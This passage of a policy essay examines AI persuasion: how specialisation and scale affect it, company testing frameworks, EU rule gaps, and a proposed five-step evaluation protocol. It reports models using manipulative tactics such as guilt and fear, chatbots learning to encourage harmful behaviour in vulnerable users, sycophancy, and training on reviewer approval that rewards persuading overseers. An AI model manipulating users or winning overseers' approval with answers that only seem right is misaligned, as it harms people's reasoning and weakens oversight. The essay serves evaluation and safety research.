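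| Leading general-purpose models | Need special training to persuade very well | Become the best persuaders | Persuade well and improve with training |
| New settings | Skills transfer poorly | Skills transfer well | General skills transfer better than trained ones |
| Who can obtain the capability | Whoever has data on what works | Leading developers and their customers | Leading developers first, then many others |

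Results for small models fit the third view best. With a reward model choosing its replies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama persuaded people about as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to haggle got better prices than much larger models. Both began as general language models. But specialisation doesn't always make up for smaller size. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on simulated listeners did worse than an 8-billion-parameter model without that training.

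Leading models out-persuaded champion debaters with only a prompt. This counts against the idea that a system needs specialised training to persuade very well, although outsiders don't know how much the developers' post-training contributed.

It is less clear whether Altman's forecast has come true. Linch calls a system "genuinely superhuman" only if it is meaningfully better in several important respects than the most gifted people, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussions or Henry Kissinger in diplomacy. By that standard, text conversations with debaters are too narrow a test, and Linch doubts that AI has reached even the level of a typical professional.

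General-purpose models have influenced opinions on hundreds of issues, beliefs in conspiracy theories, choices of books and donations to charity, so their skills transfer between tasks. The model trained to haggle kept its lead against unfamiliar sellers, but nobody tested it on other tasks. In the freight market, one specialist system did badly as soon as it faced more competition.

Tadepalli treats persuasion as a test of whether AI progress on tasks with checkable answers extends to tasks that are hard to measure. He thinks the lack of visible effects outside experiments suggests that even general-purpose models' skills transfer poorly. If he is right, neither general ability nor persuasion training has yet given models the skill of getting people to listen.

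### Is there a limit to how far people can be persuaded?

None of these routes would lead to mass persuasion if people were too hard to persuade. Barnes sets out an evolutionary argument that they are. Our ancestors could gain by manipulating others and lose by being easy to manipulate, so few simple tricks that work on most people should remain. The historical record seems consistent with this. The CIA's MKUltra programme, which tried to develop extreme forms of manipulation, had little success, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. When Altman described his fear of accidental persuasion, his interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in his experience as a professor people were "pretty hard to persuade".

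This is a good reason to doubt that a short chat with a stranger could make most people believe anything, but a weaker reason to doubt the influence of a system that someone talks to every day. Barnes notes that human persuaders have very little time for each person, while an AI companion could spend hours with everyone. Its influence might be closer to that of a spouse than a canvasser. It also might not have to change anyone's mind permanently, as long as people trusted it enough to come back before the effect wore off.

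The experiments show that any limit on persuasion is above the level of the best human persuaders tested. Hackenburg and colleagues report that, among people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. But the AI systems still failed to persuade about half of these opponents. Their lead over humans was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less).

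Reading speed may be a more immediate limit than psychology. The AI systems wrote about 1,900 words per conversation. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would spend about eight minutes of a typical 14-minute conversation reading them. If the AI wrote twice as much, reading alone would take 16 minutes. A model that already persuades by providing a lot of information can't improve much by providing more. It would need better arguments or longer conversations.

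Computing power could also run out first. In the *Levers* experiments, each tenfold increase in compute raised the effect by an average of 1.59 points. At that rate, doubling the 11.8-point effect of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o would take about 26 million times as much compute. Better training could double the effect sooner, but making models larger almost certainly won't do so on its own.

A limit on how much a short conversation can influence people would also change who could use the capability. If leading models got close to that limit, cheaper models would catch up, and special training would add little. Having an audience would then matter more than having the best model. A limit on influence over the average person would not protect against fraud, which depends on the few people who are easiest to deceive.

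### Who has the data to train a specialist?

A developer needs data on what influences people to train a specialist system, and social media platforms hold much of that data. Meta and X, for example, train their systems on their own users' reactions. If other developers can't obtain similar data, specialisation will mainly strengthen companies that already have large audiences.

This objection is convincing for clicks and purchases, but less so for opinions, because anyone with enough money can pay people to chat and then ask what they think. Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour, more than 500 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model. Those training conversations would cost about $190,000 at the same rate, not counting staff and computing.

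However, as Barnes acknowledges, what people say straight after a conversation isn't an ideal signal, because they may not mean it and may soon change their minds again. Data on lasting effects would cost much more. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the AI's effect was 6.8 times smaller several months later. If answers are otherwise equally variable, measuring this smaller effect with the same relative precision takes about 46 times as many people (6.8 squared). The conversations would then cost almost $9 million instead of $190,000, not counting payments for a second survey. A government or large company could afford that, but a small extremist group probably couldn't.

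The importance of platform data also depends on the danger:

| Danger | Useful feedback | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass opinion change | Changes in opinion, preferably months later | Anyone who can pay for surveys |
| Fraud | Payments from victims | The fraudsters |
| Dependence | Time spent and return visits | Companies that run chatbots and social platforms |
| Influence over overseers | Approval of the AI system's work | The system's developer |

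Fraudsters may have the easiest task, since they see immediately who has paid. The last row is a concern because a model could become better at persuading its overseers without anyone collecting data for that purpose. Asking reviewers whether an explanation is convincing is usually cheaper than having an expert check it, so training on reviewers' approval can reward answers that merely seem right.

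AI companies are also becoming platforms themselves. Drexler noted that AI systems can pool their experience, so a thousand copies learn from a thousand times as many cases as one. A chatbot service with a million conversations a day could collect as many in 15 minutes as a typical canvasser in the donation experiment had held in their career. Most of those conversations would not show whether anyone had changed their mind, but advertising tools that track purchases can provide part of that information.

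### Who would gain access?

If specialised systems come first, they will mainly benefit advertisers, governments and political movements that already have money and data. Kokotajlo thought this advantage could reinforce itself, because larger movements could build better tools, which would improve further with use. The likely result would be fewer and more powerful ideologies. He thought it possible but not probable that every side would instead have good tools and the truth would win more often.

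If persuasion comes mainly from general ability, the developers of the leading models will have it first. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a campaign with the most capable AI could then defeat rivals who have stronger arguments or more talented advocates. But developers sell access to their models, so rival campaigns may end up using the same one. A developer can also refuse some requests and close the accounts of people who misuse the model, though this doesn't protect against misuse by the developer.

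Cheap training on top of general models would spread the capability in two stages. Leading developers would still have an advantage, because they can use private training methods on their best models. Others could then train open models that are somewhat less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues expect this to help people who want to promote radical ideologies or stir up unrest in rival countries. These users would be harder to stop, because a developer cannot withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it.

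## What should evaluators test?

Evaluators should test how persuasive a model is on release and how persuasive it becomes when someone tries to make it more persuasive. They should also test chatbots that keep learning from users' reactions, because current rules can miss these systems. AI companies differ widely in what they test now. Google DeepMind runs manipulation experiments with people, while OpenAI no longer includes persuasion among the severe risks it tracks.

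### What AI companies test

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion. It removed persuasion in April 2025. Under the revised policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.
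- Tests can measure it.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- People could not already cause the same harm, at that scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria, but did not say which ones it fails. The last is a likely one, because propaganda usually works slowly, which gives its opponents time to respond. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

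The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risks. A threshold of thousands of deaths fits biological weapons better than election campaigns. But OpenAI promises to publish test results only for the risks it tracks, so this policy does not require it to tell the public how persuasive its models are. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model.

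Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it tests for (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model would reach the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to cause severe harm. The April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) keeps this threshold but still lists it as exploratory.

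Other companies also pay some attention to manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside weapons and cybersecurity, and Anthropic published a study of its models' persuasiveness in 2024. Outside researchers have tested whether models from Anthropic and other companies agree to persuade people of harmful things. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, several leading models tried to persuade people almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics. On plainly harmful topics, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 later almost never tried on those topics, while Gemini got worse.

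Testing whether a model will try to persuade people is useful because a model that refuses can't persuade anyone. But this measures willingness rather than ability, and users can sometimes get around refusals or train them away.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study that the company ran with 610 people in the UK before releasing the model in November 2025. Some participants talked to a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Others read flashcards that argued for or against the same position. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

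Three months later, the company tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. The largest odds ratio was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that this was below the alert threshold. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome, such as changing sides, in two groups. If 20% of people who read the flashcards change sides, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.6 gives odds of 0.9, so about 47% of people who talk to the model change sides. If only 5% of the flashcard group change sides, the same ratio means that about 16% of the model group do.

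The ratio therefore doesn't show how many more people the model influenced unless we also know the result for the flashcards. The model card gives neither that result nor the ratio that would trigger an alert, so readers can't tell how close the model came to triggering one. Google DeepMind has continued this testing, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a section on harmful manipulation that covers independent external testing.

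Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger set of experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two food supplements. The researchers invented the funds and supplements so that nobody could lose savings or take an unsuitable product.

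About a third of the participants read information cards. The others talked to the model for at least five turns. In one version, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as making people feel guilty or afraid. In the other, it had the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants could take what they believed were real actions, such as signing a petition, asking to speak to an adviser, or giving up part of a bonus. The table shows where the model had significantly more influence than the cards:

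| Topic | Strengthened existing views | Changed people's side | Petition or request for advice | Use of bonus money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Investments | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supplements | No | Only when told to manipulate | No | No |

The results for supplements may partly reflect stronger competition from the cards, which resembled reviews by ordinary people and influenced participants more than the cards on the other topics did. The model may also have been more cautious about health. Participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive on supplements than on the other topics.

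Telling the model to manipulate people changed its behaviour more than its influence. On public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one manipulative tactic with those instructions, compared with 8.8% without them, but it changed people's views and actions about equally in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less influence, and attacks on other groups with more. These are correlations, because the researchers did not control which tactic the model used in each conversation.

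Evaluators should measure both changes of opinion and manipulative tactics. An evaluator who measured only changes of opinion would have missed that one version manipulated people more than three times as often as the other. This matters because manipulation undermines people's ability to reason even if it fails to change their minds. But counting only the tactics would have led an evaluator to overestimate the difference between the two versions.

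Results for Indian participants also differed significantly from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions or spend their bonus on policy and health, even though their existing views strengthened less. A company that tests a model only on British volunteers can't assume the results apply to its users elsewhere.

### The gap between model rules and platform rules

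The EU has separate rules for powerful AI models and large platforms. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply and lists harmful manipulation among the risks they should assess.

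The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the risks they pose to elections, public debate and users' wellbeing. They must consider how their recommender and advertising systems contribute to these risks, and pay for an independent audit each year. The auditors check whether the platform has met its legal obligations, which doesn't necessarily require an experiment to measure how its feed changes opinions.

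These rules may not cover a hybrid. Suppose a shopping company with 3 million European users takes the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trains it on conversations that led to purchases. Training the original model took less than a tenth of 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The shopping company would use far less, and it is much too small for the Digital Services Act's platform audits. Neither set of rules would require it to measure how strongly its chatbot influences customers.

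The company would still have to follow consumer law and the AI Act, which, as Akbulut and colleagues note, bans certain manipulative techniques if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. But the ban doesn't help much if nobody has to look for harmful manipulation before customers complain.

Regulators are less likely to overlook large platforms. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok's use on X and extended an existing one to cover X's move to a Grok-based ranker. Even so, xAI's tests cover Grok as a model, while X's risk assessment covers the platform. To learn whether training Grok on X users' reactions made it more manipulative, someone would have to test the model and platform together.

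### A test in five steps

An evaluator can find out how much each kind of specialisation adds by testing successive versions of the same model on the same task. For example, each version could discuss a policy with randomly assigned participants, while a control group talks about something else. The steps are:

1. **Test the model as released.** Some participants should talk to it without any instruction to influence them, and others after a plain instruction to persuade. The first result shows what the model does by default, and the second provides a baseline for the later steps.
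2. **Find the best prompt.** Evaluators can try several in a small pilot, then test the winner on new people. The new participants are necessary because the winning prompt in a pilot is usually partly lucky.
3. **Add best-of-k selection.** A reward model picks each reply from a dozen or more candidates.
4. **Fine-tune the model.** Evaluators should use an amount of data and computing power that a realistic misuser could afford.
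5. **Test the finished product.** This includes its memory, advertising, access to users' data, and any training on their reactions.

At each step, evaluators should record the gain, what it cost and what data it needed. An invented example shows why. The costs assume that a recorded conversation costs about $3.40, including the participant's pay:

| Version | Shift in opinion | Still present after a month | Accurate claims | Added cost | New data needed |
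|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to persuade | 8.0 points | 3.0 points | 85% | None | None |
| Best prompt | 10.0 points | 3.8 points | 78% | $1,700 | 500 conversations |
| Best of 12 replies | 10.6 points | 4.0 points | 77% | $170,000 | 50,000 conversations |
| Fine-tuned model | 13.0 points | 5.2 points | 70% | $10,000 | None, if the previous data are available |

In this example, selection costs 100 times as much as the better prompt but adds less than a third as much persuasion. But a company that already has 50,000 suitable conversations could skip the most expensive part and fine-tune a model for $10,000. A report that gave only the final 13 points would hide this difference between an ordinary misuser and a company with a large customer database.

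The step with the largest gain also suggests which safeguards matter most. If a prompt makes a model much more dangerous, the developer needs good refusals and monitoring, because any user can write a prompt. If fine-tuning does, the developer should control access to training and think carefully before releasing the weights. If most of the gain comes from users' reactions in the finished product, evaluators won't find it by testing the underlying model.

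OpenAI already requires something similar for the risks it tracks, and the same approach would work for persuasion. Its policy calls for tests with the best available tools and with a version of the model that almost never refuses. If the company plans to release the model's weights, testers may also have to fine-tune it. OpenAI treats each test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it.

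### How to test a product that keeps learning

The fifth step is the hardest because outsiders can't recreate a product's users and data. The company could randomly give some users a version trained on thumbs-up ratings, purchases or time spent, and others a version trained without that signal. Evaluators should then compare the groups over several months, checking how much users liked the chatbot, whether they bought things they later regretted, and whether they became more dependent on it.

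Companies already run many experiments of this kind to improve their products, so the main obstacle for evaluators is access to the data. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study the risks they pose. That right doesn't cover a small company's chatbot, and existing data may not be enough if the company never ran the relevant experiment.

Averages can hide serious harm to a small group of users. In the simulations described earlier, a chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% of users who rewarded it, while treating everyone else well. If a product gave harmful advice in 90% of conversations with 2% of its users and in 1% of conversations with the rest, the overall rate would be only 2.8%. To detect this difference, evaluators could create pairs of test accounts that are identical except that one user seems lonely, addicted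 or easily led, then check whether the two accounts receive different advice.

Evaluators should also repeat the test after the product has had time to learn. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but a chatbot that changes gradually may never have one obviously faulty version to withdraw.

### Comparators and outcomes

A persuasion score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Evaluators should therefore give skilled people and a specialist system the same task as the general-purpose model. The task has to suit all three. A feed ranker can't debate a policy, but a feed ranker, a chatbot and a salesperson can each try to influence which book someone chooses. In a test of price negotiation, evaluators could compare the model with an optimiser and professional buyers.

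Evaluators should compare general-purpose models with a strong specialist, such as a ranker trained on real purchases. They should also vary the conditions, since one freight negotiator that did well in a balanced market did badly when customers became scarce.

Evaluators should give more weight to what people do than to what they say. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the model changed people's opinions about policies but didn't significantly affect how they used their bonus money. In the investment task, it affected both. Petition experiments found almost no correlation between how much a version changed opinions and how many signatures it got. An evaluator interested in fraud should therefore measure whether people hand over money or information, not whether they find the model convincing.

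Evaluators should check the accuracy of the model's claims separately from how much it shifts opinions. If two models each shift opinions by 10 points, the one that relies on made-up claims is more dangerous than the one that relies on sound evidence. Evaluators should also contact participants again after at least a month. This requires a larger sample, because faded effects are harder to measure and some people won't answer the second survey.

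### Can simulated people replace real ones?

Simulated participants cost little, can't be harmed, and let evaluators run thousands of conversations overnight. Their results can also be accurate. When models wrote product descriptions to win over a simulated audience, real people preferred the trained model's versions at nearly the same rate as the simulated audience did.

Conversations are harder to simulate. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones, probably because the simulated users behaved differently. The choice of simulated listener can also matter more than the persuader's training.

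Google DeepMind counts manipulative tactics partly in simulated conversations, but uses human participants to test whether they work. It found that Gemini 3 Pro used these tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but found no evidence that the newer model was more effective. Without human participants, evaluators could have mistaken the increase in attempts for an increase in ability.

A reasonable compromise is to screen prompts on simulated listeners and then test the best ones on people, for instance the top five out of 200. Evaluators should also test a few prompts that did badly in the simulation, because if those work as well on people as the top five, the simulation isn't a useful filter. They shouldn't test a model on the same simulated listeners they trained it on, because it may have learned the listeners' quirks rather than anything about people.

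### How often should companies repeat human tests?

Google DeepMind fully tests a new frontier model before its first public release. It repeats the full assessment for later versions only if they are materially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier safety conclusion. It judges this partly from general benchmarks, which mostly measure skills such as reasoning and coding.

General benchmarks are an unreliable guide to social skill. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than Gemini 3 Pro on a range of benchmarks, but the largest odds ratio in the manipulation test did not change. Benchmarks could also miss a gain in social skill, which is more worrying. One update to GPT-4o made it 3.5 points more persuasive, apparently without making it larger. General ability predicts some social skills. For example, stronger models made fewer costly mistakes in negotiations,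 but did not consistently get a larger share of the profit.

The obvious objection to testing every update is cost. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed to compare two versions:

people per version ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, an evaluator needs about 820 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 3.5-point improvement. Paying everyone in both groups £12 an hour for 20 minutes would cost about £6,500. Detecting a difference of 0.63 points, the average gain from adding a reward model to commercial models, would take about 25,000 people per version and cost about £200,000. Measuring opinions before and after each conversation would reduce the number of people needed, and therefore the cost, in both cases.

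A large developer can therefore easily afford to look for substantial changes, though not for every small one. The failure to find a difference between Gemini 3 Pro and the previous model doesn't prove that there was none. At most 421 people talked to each model, and by the same formula, a study with groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more on a 0–100 opinion scale. This is a rough guide because the Gemini study used other measures.

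To avoid hiring debating champions for every release, developers could compare skilled people with a reference model once a year, and compare each new model with that reference model in between. The reference model should stay unchanged and available, and each comparison should use new participants assigned at random. Otherwise, a change in the participants or in the news could be mistaken for a difference between the models.

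### The ethics of building a manipulative system

The proposed tests require researchers to make a model more manipulative on purpose. A badly designed test could harm participants, and the model could harm others if someone stole it.

The best-known warning is the University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum. For about four months from late 2024, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments, some under invented identities. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the model that the users had given informed consent, but none had. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025.

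The researchers argued that the test would be realistic only if people did not know about the experiment. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the protests, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

In their draft results, comments tailored to the user's inferred characteristics changed minds about 18% of the time, and generic AI comments about 17%. Comments from a model fine-tuned on the forum's successful arguments did so about 9% of the time, still around three times the human rate. This fits other evidence that imitating persuasive examples is a weak form of training, but an unpublished draft is poor evidence, and repeating the experiment to check it would be unethical.

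Evaluators can sometimes run realistic tests without deceiving people who haven't agreed to take part. In the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion, researchers recruited and paid people to use a chatbot, and could still study arguments that participants weren't expecting. Akbulut and colleagues misled participants about the funds and charities, but corrected this afterwards with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz.

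Researchers could reduce the risks further by choosing subjects where a lasting change would do little harm, and by having half of the conversations argue for each side. Arguing both sides equally limits the overall effect on opinion, but doesn't protect an individual who ends up believing something false. Researchers should therefore test whether a correction works.

Evaluators also need to protect what they build. A reward model trained to recognise persuasive replies may be especially sensitive because someone could use it with many language models. Evaluators could publish how much the reward model increased persuasion and roughly what it cost without releasing the model or its training conversations.

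### Is it enough to test the released model?

The main argument for testing only the released model is that most people will use that version. Developers can't test every way someone could modify it, and whoever modifies it to manipulate customers should be responsible for the result. Building manipulative versions for testing also creates some of the danger that testing is supposed to prevent. In the largest experiments on persuasion, selecting replies with a reward model barely made commercial models more persuasive.

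OpenAI takes a similar view of the risks it tracks. If a model hasn't reached a high-risk threshold, the company's fine-tuned versions of it ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. Fortune reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

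Testing only the released model is reasonable for a closed model that customers can't fine-tune and that doesn't learn from their reactions. The tests still have to include a serious search for effective prompts, since any user can try those. Testing only the released model is much harder to justify for an open model, because others can fine-tune it and the developer can't withdraw it. Evaluators should check before release whether a few thousand dollars of training would make it dangerous.

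It is also weak when the developer itself does the specialising. A company that trains its chatbot on approval or sales can't attribute the result to someone else's modification, and it has the data to test what changed. Developers could run the prompt test for every major update, and the selection and fine-tuning tests once per generation of models. They should repeat the full set before releasing weights, opening a fine-tuning service or adding a new reward based on users' behaviour. The most expensive and ethically difficult experiments would then be rare, but testing would still cover the changes most likely to turn a general-purpose model into a hybrid.
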